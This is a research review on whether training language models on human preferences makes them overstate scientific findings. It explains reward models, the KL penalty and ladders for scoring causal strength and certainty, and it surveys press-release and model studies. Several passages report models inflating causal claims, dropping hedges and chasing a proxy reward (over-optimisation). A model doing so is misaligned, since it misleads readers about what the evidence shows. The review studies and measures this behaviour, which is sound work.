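# Accuracy costs when language models are trained to make information engaging

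## How findings are retold and how models are trained on preferences

Large language models now explain a good deal of research to people who will never read the papers, by summarizing studies, answering health questions and rewriting abstracts in plain words. Developers train these models partly on human preferences. People compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people prefer retellings that claim more than the study did, this training could teach the model to exaggerate.

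Here, *overstatement* means a retelling that claims more than its source does. A retelling can overstate causal strength (how firmly it presents one thing as the cause of another), certainty (how sure it sounds) or scope (the people, places and times it covers).

### A finding and its popular version

Suppose that a journal article reports the following. The study is invented.

> Among 4,200 Danish nurses aged 50 to 70, drinking two or three cups of coffee a day was associated with fewer strokes over nine years. This may be because coffee protects against stroke.

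A popular site retells it:

> It's official: coffee prevents strokes.

| Kind of overstatement | Journal article | Popular version |
|---|---|---|
| Causal strength | "was associated with" | "prevents" |
| Certainty | "may reflect" | "It's official" |
| Scope | Danish nurses aged 50 to 70, two or three cups a day, nine years | anyone, any amount, any time |

The researchers in this example asked the nurses what they drank and counted the strokes, without telling anyone to drink coffee. Such observational data fit several explanations, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) point out for wine and disease in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. Coffee might protect against stroke. Nurses with early signs of illness might give up coffee. Or the coffee drinkers might differ in some other way that protects them, such as income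 or exercise. Sumner and colleagues grade causal wording on a seven-point scale, where "associated with" is at the third step and an unconditional "increases" is at the seventh. "Prevents" also belongs at the seventh step.

The popular version, "Coffee prevents strokes", drops "may", a hedge that marks the claim as tentative, and states the claim as fact. It is also a generic, a statement about a whole category without a qualifier such as "some" or "most". It leaves out the nurses, their ages and the number of cups of coffee.

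All three changes go in the same direction here, but they don't always. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which a paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and the adolescents' dieting and unhealthy weight control. The retelling said that parents talking to kids about weight "could" cause eating disorders. This made the claim causal and more general, but less certain, a difference that a single score for "exaggeration" would hide. Wührl and colleagues rate sensationalism, meaning language that aims at an emotional reaction, separately because such language can still state a finding accurately.

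### Four things that "engaging" can mean

People who call a text engaging may mean that it is easy to read, that raters like it, that people click on or share it, or that its tone is warm. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others, and in several studies it doesn't.

People often prefer text that takes little effort to process because it feels better to read. Markowitz (2024) reviews the psychology behind this preference in *From complexity to clarity*. In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) drew on more than 30,000 field experiments at *The Washington Post* and the website Upworthy and found that readers preferred simpler headlines. Professional writers did not show this pattern in a follow-up experiment. However, in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of reading ease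 on clicks across 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. The headlines in each pair were written for the same article and shown to visitors at random. Negative emotion words and greater length did increase clicks.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Shulman and colleagues counted common words as part of simplicity, while Gligorić and colleagues used a formula based on word and sentence length and held emotion, pronouns and headline length constant. Still, a writer who wants clicks would write a slightly different headline from one who wants readability. Linguistic features offer both writers little guidance, since using all of them together identified the winning headline in 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

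What people click on also differs from what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 Twitter users about the ten posts the ranking algorithm would have shown them first and the ten latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicting behaviour such as replies, reposts and lingering. Overall, users rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological posts, and they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the chronological list.

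Raters' approval also differs from votes. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from the question sites Zhihu and Quora and from Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They asked language models to write answers aimed at different levels of popularity. For higher levels, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Real votes were associated more with emotional and vivid writing, and slightly negatively with explicit reasoning. A predictor trained on the models' answers ranked other model answers almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but its correlation on real answers was −0.07. Model judges (language models that score other texts) also predicted votes poorly. Three of the four had average correlations with real votes between −0.13 and zero, and the best reached 0.18.

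Still, when 100 annotators chose which of two answers they would rather like or endorse, they picked the AI answer over a matched human one in 60% of comparisons. Nobody posted the AI answers, so the number of votes they would have received is unknown. But training a model on annotators' choices probably optimizes for something different from training it on votes.

Warmth concerns the relation to the reader more than the claim. Lambert's textbook on preference training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), compares two replies to a person panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the situation stressful, says the reaction is normal, and then gives much the same advice. A warm answer about coffee could likewise keep every qualification: "I can see why you'd hope your morning cup is protecting you. In one group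 of nurses, the coffee drinkers did have fewer strokes, but the study can't show whether coffee was the reason." Whether models trained to be warm keep such qualifications has to be tested directly, because evidence about clicks can't answer that question.

### True sentences that mislead, and simple ones that don't

A retelling can mislead without containing a false sentence. For example, a retelling of a hypothetical study might accurately report that nurses who drank coffee had fewer strokes, then ask, "Time for another cup?" The question asserts nothing, but most readers will conclude that coffee protects them.

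Even careful wording can lead readers to infer a cause from a correlation. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, gave participants sentences about made-up things, such as "Themaglin is associated with an increased risk of Pneuben", so that they could not rely on medical knowledge, and asked which caused which. When the sentence mentioned a lower risk, as the coffee finding does, 94% of responses named the first thing as the cause. Participants in that experiment had to choose a direction, which may have pushed them toward a causal answer. In a later experiment they could answer that a third factor caused both, but they still typically chose the first thing as the cause when the sentence mentioned risk or probability. When the sentence said only "is associated with", 47% inferred a cause.

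Gershman and Ullman concede that some participants may have taken "X is associated with risk" to mean "doing X", or may have confused the direction of a risk with the direction of a cause. The reader ends up with the causal belief either way, so the distinction hardly matters for judging a retelling. A retelling can therefore pass a comparison with the journal article's wording and still leave readers mistaken, as can the article's own sentence. Evaluators need to measure what readers conclude separately from what the text asserts.

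A writer can simplify a finding without exaggerating it. For example, "In one group of nurses in their fifties and sixties, coffee drinkers had fewer strokes. The study can't tell us whether coffee was the reason" is much easier to read than the journal's prose and claims no more. It leaves out the number of nurses and the nine years, but that isn't a fault in itself. Sumner and colleagues note that news has a different purpose from a journal article and need not express claims in the same way.

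There is some evidence that models can simplify text without inflating its claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five language models either paraphrase sentences from radiology reports or simplify them for patients, then used a model judge to check whether the certainty had shifted in either direction. Four of the five shifted it less often when simplifying. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, shifted the certainty of 29% of sentences when paraphrasing and 20% when simplifying. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which went from 24% when paraphrasing to 27% when simplifying. Asking for scientific findings to be rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* made shifts more common, raising the Claude model's rate from 48% under plain paraphrase to 75%. The style a request evokes seems to contribute more to these shifts than the use of short words.

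People who retell findings do not always overstate them either. In the 800 pairs of findings that Wührl and colleagues had people label, 42.5% of the news versions were more general than the paper and 28.5% were more specific, though these figures are rough because the annotators agreed only loosely. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, expected from earlier work that news would remove hedges, but they found that findings sounded less certain in the news than in abstracts. Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, saw the same for abstracts, but found that journalists tended to overstate findings that the papers discussed in their limitations sections. A fair test therefore has to count understatement too, because a model that weakens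 as many claims as it strengthens is inaccurate but has no bias toward overstatement.

### How preference training works

A language model is first trained on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but answers questions badly. When Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush, then rambled about an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar.

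Developers turn this model into an assistant by *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect questions with good answers and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each successive token of those answers. If the example answers say "coffee prevents strokes", the model will learn to write that way by imitation. This training doesn't require anyone to choose between two answers.

*Preference optimization* trains the model to produce answers that people, or a model of people, choose over others. In the standard version, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model* on the choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with its output changed, so that it reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. To link rewards to choices they use the Bradley–Terry rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two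 answers to one question, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this rule. If raters chose the overstated coffee answer over the careful one 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead would be about 0.4 points.

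The reward model is trained on which answer the rater chose, without the reason. A rater may have picked "coffee prevents strokes" because it was short, sounded confident, or answered the question. If the question was only "Is coffee good for me?", neither the rater nor the reward model is given the study to compare the answer with.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. Left alone, this would push the model into whatever odd corner of language the reward model happens to overrate. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for the real goal, and the failure that follows from chasing it too hard is over-optimization. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, they maximize

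average reward of answers from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, one samples answers from π, divides each answer's probability under π by its probability under π₀, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets how heavily divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to increase reward.

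*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this objective. In the ideal model, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. When β is small, a slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

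The formula has no term for truth. It penalizes only departures from the starting model, so a model that overstated findings before preference training is not penalized for continuing to do so. If the starting model already writes both "may lower" and "lowers", shifting from one toward the other adds only a small penalty, even though the difference can matter a great deal to a patient.

### The suspected chain of causes

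The hypothesis is that audiences prefer overstated retellings of findings, reward models trained on their choices score such retellings higher, and optimizing language models for those scores makes overstatement more common. No known study has trained a model on an engagement signal and then scored its retellings for causal strength, certainty and scope together, so the hypothesis is supported only by evidence about the separate steps.

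Any of these steps could fail. Upworthy's readers clicked more on headlines with negative words, but that doesn't show they would click more on "prevents" than on "may prevent". Raters might favour the popular coffee line only because it is shorter, in which case a short, careful version would do as well. A high β might keep training from changing the model much.

Models may also have learned to raise certainty before preference training. Belem and colleagues found that most of their models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. They suggest that models may have absorbed the conventions of science journalism from their original training text, or that preference training may favour answers that sound decisive, but don't claim to have shown either. The finding fits both explanations because all five models in their main comparison had gone through post-training and were not compared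 with their earlier versions.

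## Scoring causal claims in retold findings

Testing whether training makes a model exaggerate causal claims requires a repeatable way to measure exaggeration. Researchers developed one for press releases and news stories, and it also works for a model's answers. The scorer identifies the study's design, finds the main claim in the source and in the retelling, rates both on a scale of causal strength, and records the difference.

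### How to score a retelling

The study's design comes first because it determines how strong a claim the evidence can support. In the invented coffee study, the researchers only recorded what the nurses drank, so "coffee prevents strokes" overstates the result. If they had told randomly chosen nurses to drink coffee and then seen fewer strokes among them, "coffee prevents strokes" would be accurate, and "coffee is linked to fewer strokes" would understate the result. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore call a claim "aligned" when it is strong and the study was an experiment, or cautious and the study was correlational.

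A program can tell observational studies from clinical trials quite well. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, trained one on 50,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research whose staff had labelled them by study type. It reached an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true cases that it finds.

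Next, the scorer finds the main claim in both the retelling and the journal article. For press releases and news stories, Sumner and colleagues took it from the title and first two sentences, because journalists put the main point first. Yu and colleagues checked 100 press releases and found the main claim elsewhere in only two. For the journal article, Sumner's team read the abstract and discussion, while Yu's team used only the conclusion of the abstract. A chatbot's answer has no fixed layout, and its strongest claim may appear in a closing recap, so it is safer to read the whole answer and take the strongest claim. The two claims must concern the same two things. A sentence about coffee and blood pressure can't count as an exaggeration of a finding about coffee and stroke.

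The scorer then places both claims on the ladder below, which uses Sumner's steps with coffee examples. The last column applies a simpler rule from *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020), which only separates claims that suit correlational evidence from claims that don't.

| Step | Kind of statement | Example | Too strong for a correlational study? |
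|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | "Time for another cup?" | not scored |
| 2 | No relation | "Coffee makes no difference to strokes" | no |
| 3 | Correlational | "Coffee is associated with fewer strokes" | no |
| 4 | Ambiguous | "Coffee linked to lower stroke risk" | no |
| 5 | Conditionally causal | "Coffee may prevent strokes" | no |
| 6 | "Can" | "Coffee can prevent strokes" | yes |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | "Coffee prevents strokes" | yes |

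The popular version of the coffee study, "coffee prevents strokes", is at step 7. The article makes two claims about coffee and stroke. One sentence reports an association, which is step 3, and the next says this "may be because coffee protects against stroke", which is step 5. Under Sumner's rule, the stronger claim sets the score, so the article scores 5 and the popular version moves the claim from 5 to 7. If the article had reported only the association, the move would have been from 3 to 7.

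The steps are ranks, not units of measurement. Going from "associated with" to "linked to" may not matter as much as going from "can prevent" to "prevents", although each is one step. Recording where each claim started and ended, including downward moves, is therefore better than averaging the differences.

### "May", "can" and other hard cases

Suppose a second site writes "Coffee may prevent strokes". This does not exaggerate the whole article, which also says "may". But an article that reported only the association would score 3, and the site's sentence scores 5, so Sumner's team would count the sentence as exaggerated. Bratton's team would not, because they allow "may" for any correlational study.

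Sumner's rule is more logical, since "may prevent" raises the possibility of a cause and "associated with" does not. Bratton's rule reflects how readers interpret the words. Bratton and colleagues explain that readers did not consistently rank "might", "may", "could", "linked to" or "associated with" above one another, but did rank "can cause" and plain causal statements as stronger. Both rules are defensible, and a scorer who keeps the original step numbers can apply either later.

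"Can" is easy to misclassify because it looks like a hedge. "Coffee can prevent strokes" means that coffee does prevent them, at least sometimes, which the nurses' data don't establish, while "coffee may prevent strokes" leaves open whether coffee has any effect. Yu and colleagues use four levels (not a claim, correlational, conditionally causal and directly causal) and list "can" among the signs of a directly causal claim.

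A scorer can also mistake a comparison between groups for a causal claim. "Coffee drinkers have fewer strokes" contains no word like "associated", but it only reports a difference between people who drink coffee and people who don't. Yu's team classify a similar sentence, about suicide risk at higher elevations, as correlational.

Retellings that make no claim need a separate count. Sumner's team could not compare texts at step 1. If a scorer drops such texts, a model that answers with teasing questions will look more accurate than one that states a claim.

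The ladder compares a retelling with its source, but the source may already overstate its findings. Bratton and colleagues estimate that 40% of the 168 observational papers they collected made causal claims. A model that faithfully repeats such a claim is not counted as overstating it, but the reader still gets an unjustified claim. Bratton's team excluded those papers. Someone testing a model could instead keep them and record both whether the retelling claims more than the paper and whether it claims more than the study design supports. The second takes some judgement, because a large, replicated observational study that accounts for other factors can sometimes support a causal conclusion.

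The ladder also grades only the wording, and a retelling on step 3 can still mislead, as the experiments by Gershman and Ullman showed.

### Exaggeration in press releases and news

Sumner and colleagues applied their ladder to 462 press releases about health-related research, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. Scoring each release with its article and news stories took three to four hours. A second person scored about a quarter of the releases and articles and a fifth of the news stories, and the two scorers agreed 91% of the time.

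The team also checked whether a text gave readers more direct advice to change their behaviour than the article did, and whether it applied results from animals, cells or simulations to people when the article didn't. Each percentage covers only the releases to which the question applied, so the 33% for causal claims is out of 182 releases about correlational studies, not all 462.

| What the text exaggerated | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
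|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 85 of 213 (40%) | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Causal claims | 60 of 182 (33%) | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal results applied to humans | 38 of 105 (36%) | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. Exaggerated news was therefore about four and a half times as common after an exaggerated release. The odds ratio is roughly 20 because it divides odds of 81 to 19 (about 4.3) by odds of 18 to 82 (about 0.22).

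Sumner's study is correlational, so concluding from it that press officers cause exaggerated news would be a jump to step 7 on its own ladder. Some journal articles may be more likely to be exaggerated, for example because the finding is exciting and the wording is loose. A press officer and a journalist could then exaggerate the same paper independently. Sumner's team concede this, though they point to other evidence that journalists rely heavily on press releases. They don't blame press officers, since scientists usually help to draft releases and approve them. They also found no clear sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

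Adams and colleagues ran a trial that can separate these explanations. They suggested changes to some press releases so that the causal claims would fit the evidence, and left the claims in others alone. News headlines then fitted the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had set out to correct the release's headline, compared with 52% elsewhere. For the main claims in the body of the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, too close to show an effect. These comparisons count every release in its assigned group, including those whose press offices rejected the suggestions and those that needed no correction, which dilutes any effect. The wording of a release therefore probably influences headlines, but the differences in the trial were far smaller than the gap between 81% and 18%.

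A replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), found similar rates of causal exaggeration and a similarly strong link between exaggeration in press releases and in news. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) used a five-category ladder to score medical news for physicians in Germany. According to the replication, 45% of the headlines in that study made a stronger causal claim than the corresponding journal article.

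### The fall after 2014

Sumner's paper attracted much attention from press officers. To find out whether the officers had changed their habits, Bratton and colleagues compared releases from the first half of 2014, before the paper appeared, with releases from the first half of 2015. The releases came from the same 20 universities and the *BMJ*, which had published the paper. Software removed references to the year so the scorers wouldn't know which period a text came from. Among the 98 releases about observational studies whose articles had not already overstated the cause, the rate of exaggeration fell from 28% to 13%.

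The publicity may have worked, but Bratton's team give other explanations. Health news was facing scrutiny from several directions at the time. Press offices also change staff, and new people may write differently. Or 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. The confidence intervals are wide, from 16% to 45% for 2014 and from 6% to 25% for 2015. The comparison also lacked a group of press offices that hadn't heard of the paper, so nobody can say how much the rate would have fallen anyway.

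The longer record doesn't settle the matter. The rate for 2011, under nearly the same rule, was 19%, so exaggeration seems to have risen before it fell, as one would expect from random variation in small samples. Yu and colleagues found a slight decline in a much larger collection from 2008 to 2020, but did not know why.

The 19% exaggeration rate comes from the same 2011 press releases in which Sumner's team had found 33%. Most of the difference arises because the later scoring no longer counted a change from "associated with" to "may cause" as exaggeration. A model's exaggeration rate can be compared with a human rate only if both were scored on the same scale.

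The share of news stories that were exaggerated fell from 30% to 20%, a smaller drop than in the releases and one that chance could explain. Bratton's team calculated that if about 70% of exaggerated releases and 15% of the others lead to exaggerated stories, cutting exaggerated releases from 28% to 13% should lower the share of exaggerated stories from about 30% to 22%. The result fits that prediction, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

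### Automatic detection

Scoring each release by hand takes hours, which is too slow for thousands of model answers. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, tried to automate the work. They took the hand-scored releases from Sumner's study and its replication, matched each to a sentence from the article's abstract, and reduced the scale of claim strength to four levels. The release exaggerated the abstract's claim in 144 of the 663 pairs, downplayed it in 113 and kept the same strength in 406.

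One approach shows a program both sentences and has it decide directly whether the press release exaggerates. The other has the program grade each sentence separately, then compares the grades. Because there were few labelled examples, both approaches turn the task into filling in a blank, which language models already do well. For instance, the program reads what scientists claim and what reporters claim, then completes a sentence about the reporters' claims. Words such as "mistaken" or "false" in the blank count towards exaggeration, and "preliminary" counts towards playing down. Programs trained this way then label thousands of unscored pairs, and a final program learns from those labels.

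Grading the sentences separately worked better. Its best F1 score, averaged over the three possible answers, was 61 out of 100, against 47 for judging the pair directly. A program that always answered "same strength" would be right on 61% of the pairs but would get an average F1 of only about 25, because it would never detect an exaggeration. Wright and Augenstein warn that their test favours separate grading, since the correct answers came from comparing grades. A program can also give the right answer for a pair after grading one of the sentences wrongly. If the abstract uses "associated with" and the release uses "causes", a program that grades "causes" as "may cause" will still report an exaggeration.

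The programs did best when both sentences were correlational, or when a release strengthened a correlational abstract. They did worst when one sentence stated a causal claim outright and the other hedged it with "may", whether the hedge was in the abstract or the release. They also did poorly when both sentences were plainly causal. A detector of this kind would probably catch a change from "coffee is associated with fewer strokes" to "coffee prevents strokes", but it could easily miss a change from "coffee may prevent strokes" to "coffee prevents strokes".

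This weakness is a problem for testing the effects of training. Dropping "may" is the smallest edit that turns a cautious causal claim into a confident one, and readers notice the difference. If training mainly removes hedges, a detector that misses this edit would underestimate the harm. Wright and Augenstein used RoBERTa, a small language model by today's standards, and newer model judges may well do better. Their overall accuracy won't show whether they do, so evaluators need to test them specifically on changes from "may" to "does".

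Yu and colleagues applied separate grading to a much larger sample of 16,431 pairs of press releases and papers about observational studies. They found that 22% of the releases turned a correlational finding into a directly causal one, and that releases from universities did so about one and a half times as often as those from journals. They checked only for changes from correlation to direct causation, which are among the easier changes to detect.

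In the thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (Wright, 2022), which includes the exaggeration study, Wright argues that fact-checking is poorly suited to this problem because it sorts claims into true and false. Wright proposes comparing two texts about the same finding to measure how the information changes between them. A model's answer should be judged the same way, because "Coffee prevents strokes" could be true and still misreport the study of nurses.

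### Causal claims in models' answers

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave three models, all since superseded, 1,000 abstracts about spurious correlations, such as one between air quality in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. They asked the models to write a headline for each abstract in the role of a journalist, and people graded the headlines on Yu's four levels. GPT-4o-Mini wrote causal headlines in 35.4% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.5%. Asking the models to write as the senior researcher behind the study lowered the rate for GPT-4o-Mini and Claude, but not for Gemini.

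Carro's team compared these rates with the 22% that Yu's team found in press releases, and concluded that Claude did slightly better than people. The comparison is unfair to the models because Carro's figures include headlines with "might", while Yu's include only directly causal claims. Some of the abstracts also used causal language themselves, so not every causal headline went beyond its source. Finally, a model might write a joking headline about avocado toast but still report a medical finding soberly.

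Newer models rarely turned an association into a cause when they had to quote their source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. A model judge checked whether each quotation supported its claim and, if not, classified the error. Among roughly 7,000 claims with a usable quotation, it found 12 that presented an association as a cause. Five were from Claude Opus 5, and no other model had more than two.

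That is only partly reassuring. Guidelines mostly recommend treatments and report few bare correlations, so the models had few chances to turn a correlation into a causal claim. The judge also gave each faulty claim a single label, so a claim that both added an unsupported detail and overstated the causal link may appear in the table only as an added detail, by far the most common fault. Two human annotators agreed closely with the judge about whether quotations supported claims, but this is weaker evidence that the judge labeled the faults correctly.

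Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether models remain careful about causes when they give advice based on a finding. Okumura wrote six scenarios about organizations adopting AI at work, each with a correlation that could not establish a cause. In the academic version of one scenario, report-writing time at a consulting firm had fallen by 40% after it adopted AI, and the model had to say whether this showed that AI improves efficiency. In the advisory version, a manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI too. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, each answered both versions of every scenario ten times, for a total of 480 trials.

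A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer counted as keeping its causal caution if it scored at least 2, which required it to name a specific problem, such as another factor that could explain the result. Depending on which model wrote the answers, 91.7% to 100% of the academic ones met this threshold, but only 6.7% to 18.3% of the advisory ones did.

The gap is much less striking because five of the six advisory prompts leave out the finding. In one, a manager wants to adopt AI agents to make the company more efficient and asks where to start. Each answer came from a fresh session, so the correlation that called for caution was not in the model's context. The one advisory prompt that kept the finding, about the 40% drop in writing time, got cautious answers in 34 of 40 trials, compared with 1 of 200 for the other five combined.

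Okumura attributes the difference to the kind of request. The prompt with the finding asked an open question, "How should we judge this?", while the others asked for a plan or for help persuading a board. That may be part of the explanation, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the missing data. Okumura left the figures out on purpose, to change only the context of the question, but this changed the information as well. The results therefore show that models seldom volunteer doubts about causes when asked for an implementation plan, but not that they drop those doubts when they retell a finding.

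The academic prompts also made it easier for the model to be cautious, because they told it to examine the data in terms of causal relationships. All the prompts were in Japanese, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was one of the models under test. Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were advisory answers by Claude Opus 4.7. The scale also differs from the ladder of causal strength, since an answer could score 2 for naming a possible confounding factor and still say that AI "cuts" writing time.

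Okumura suggests that models hold back their doubts when a user wants advice because training on human feedback rewards helpfulness. A short follow-up request to reconsider the causes brought most of the caution back, which Okumura takes as evidence that the models could still express those doubts. But the study compares prompts, not models before and after training, so the role of training remains a hypothesis. A model could have picked up the same habit by imitating business writing, where plans for introducing new software seldom mention confounding.

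## Scoring certainty and lost hedges

Wright and Augenstein's programs were worst at detecting a dropped "may". Such hedges need a separate score because causal strength and certainty can change in opposite directions, as happened in the retelling about parents and eating disorders.

### What hedges do

Fahnestock (1986), in *Accommodating Science*, compared research reports in the journal *Science* with short accounts of the same work in a popular magazine from the same publisher. In one report, on a newly discovered bee that eats carrion, the researcher wrote that the bees "appear to" break down flesh with a secretion. Tagged bees kept returning to a carcass all day, "suggesting" that they passed the food to other workers in the nest. The magazine account omitted both hedges and described the bees coating the flesh with an enzyme, partly digesting it, flying home and regurgitating it to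 their fellow workers.

According to Fahnestock, scientists hedge because expert readers may attack any inference that goes beyond the data. Popular writers have less space and don't face such attacks. They also have to show readers why a finding matters, which is hard to do while saying it might not be real. This explanation resembles the hypothesis about language models, with a magazine's audience in place of the raters.

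In 1980, two psychologists reported that a search for mathematically gifted children had found far more boys than girls. They wrote that they favored the hypothesis that sex differences in mathematics result from superior male ability, but added that their data fitted numerous other hypotheses. *Newsweek* quoted the claim but left out the opening words, "We favor the hypothesis that". *Time* reported that males "inherently" have more mathematical ability.

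Some hedges remain even in Fahnestock's examples. One report on the mathematics study kept the word "possibility", and the magazine's item on a cancer gene kept "may have caused". Fahnestock picked the pairs to illustrate the changes and did not count them, so they can't show how often popular writers drop hedges.

Fahnestock also tried a five-step scale from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. Its steps, from least to most certain, are open speculation, claims marked with "may" or "suggests", claims qualified only by a citation, textbook facts, and facts so familiar that experts never state them. The bee story moved from the second step to the fourth. But Fahnestock worried that the scale might lend the exercise "a specious rigor", because certainty also depends on context. For example, when Watson and Crick coyly wrote that their structure for DNA suggested "a possible copying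 mechanism", their first readers did not take "possible" at face value.

Counting hedges is therefore a crude way to measure certainty. It would also miss a change from "we show" to "we prove", because neither phrase contains a hedge. Pei and Jurgens found that hedge counts predicted people's ratings of certainty less well than trained models did.

### Certainty, truth and calibration

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds. It is separate from whether the text is true and from calibration, which is how closely a model's reported confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model puts 80% confidence on each of 100 claims, about 80 of them will be true. Such a model could still make a retelling sound surer than its source.

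Models' reported beliefs about a finding don't explain why they change its certainty when rewriting it. Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported or opposed each finding, then compared the answers with the shifts in certainty that the same models introduced. The correlation was about −0.1. This weakens the defense that a model strengthens a claim because it has learned about other evidence for it.

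### How often people change certainty

The best human figures come from SPICED, a dataset by Wright and colleagues. It pairs findings from papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science with sentences from news stories and tweets. People scored each pair from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (the same information). Wührl and colleagues kept only pairs that scored above 4, which excludes badly garbled retellings, and removed those that were almost identical.

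Raters with a degree in a relevant field saw one finding at a time and rated its certainty on a four-point scale. In the instructions' examples, "Sunscreen prevents skin cancer" was certain, "can prevent" somewhat certain, "could prevent" somewhat uncertain and "might prevent" uncertain. Certainty differed between the paper and the retelling in 60% of pairs. The retelling was more certain in 33.0% of news pairs and 32.9% of tweet pairs, so it was less certain in about 27% of pairs overall. Certainty rose most often in computer science (43.5%) and least often in medicine (29.1%).

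Most of these changes were small, and the most common was from "somewhat certain" to "certain". Larger changes were almost evenly split between the two directions. Wührl and colleagues found that 15% of findings that were certain in the paper came across as uncertain in the retelling, and 13% went the other way.

The raters agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between two people's ratings. The instructions may have contributed, because they listed "can prevent skin cancer" as somewhat certain and "can cause diabetes" as somewhat uncertain. Because each text was rated alone, two raters could give different scores to the same sentence, and if one copy came from the paper and the other from the news, the pair would count as changed. Some of the 60% must come from this disagreement.

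*Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases about the genetics of cancer, smoking and obesity with 71 news stories that followed. It found no clear trend in the news toward determinism, the suggestion that a gene settles the outcome. The press releases had already left out qualifications and used phrases such as "fat gene". Belem and colleagues cite this study as one of three sources for the statement that people inflate around 30% of findings. That figure fits the ratings by Wührl and colleagues, but this study can't support it, because it measured determinism and found no clear trend in the news. The University of Pennsylvania's *Distortions in Genetic Research News* describes later work on cancer genetics that attributes more of the distortion to the news stage, because claims in press releases were likely to be more accurate than claims in news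 stories.

### Comparing two texts directly

Belem and colleagues avoid rating texts one at a time. If c(text) is how certain a text sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift between a source and its retelling is

δ = c(retelling) − c(source)

Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. They split it into upward shifts, where the retelling sounds surer than its source, and downward shifts, where it sounds less sure. If 30 of 100 retellings shift upward, 15 shift downward and 55 sound equally sure, the distortion is 45%. The measure counts shifts regardless of size.

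In practice, Belem and colleagues never calculate c, because earlier programs that tried to do so gave nearly everything a high score. One program gave a certainty score of 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of liver disease, and 0.999 to a version with "strongly support". Belem and colleagues instead use GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two texts presents its main finding more confidently.

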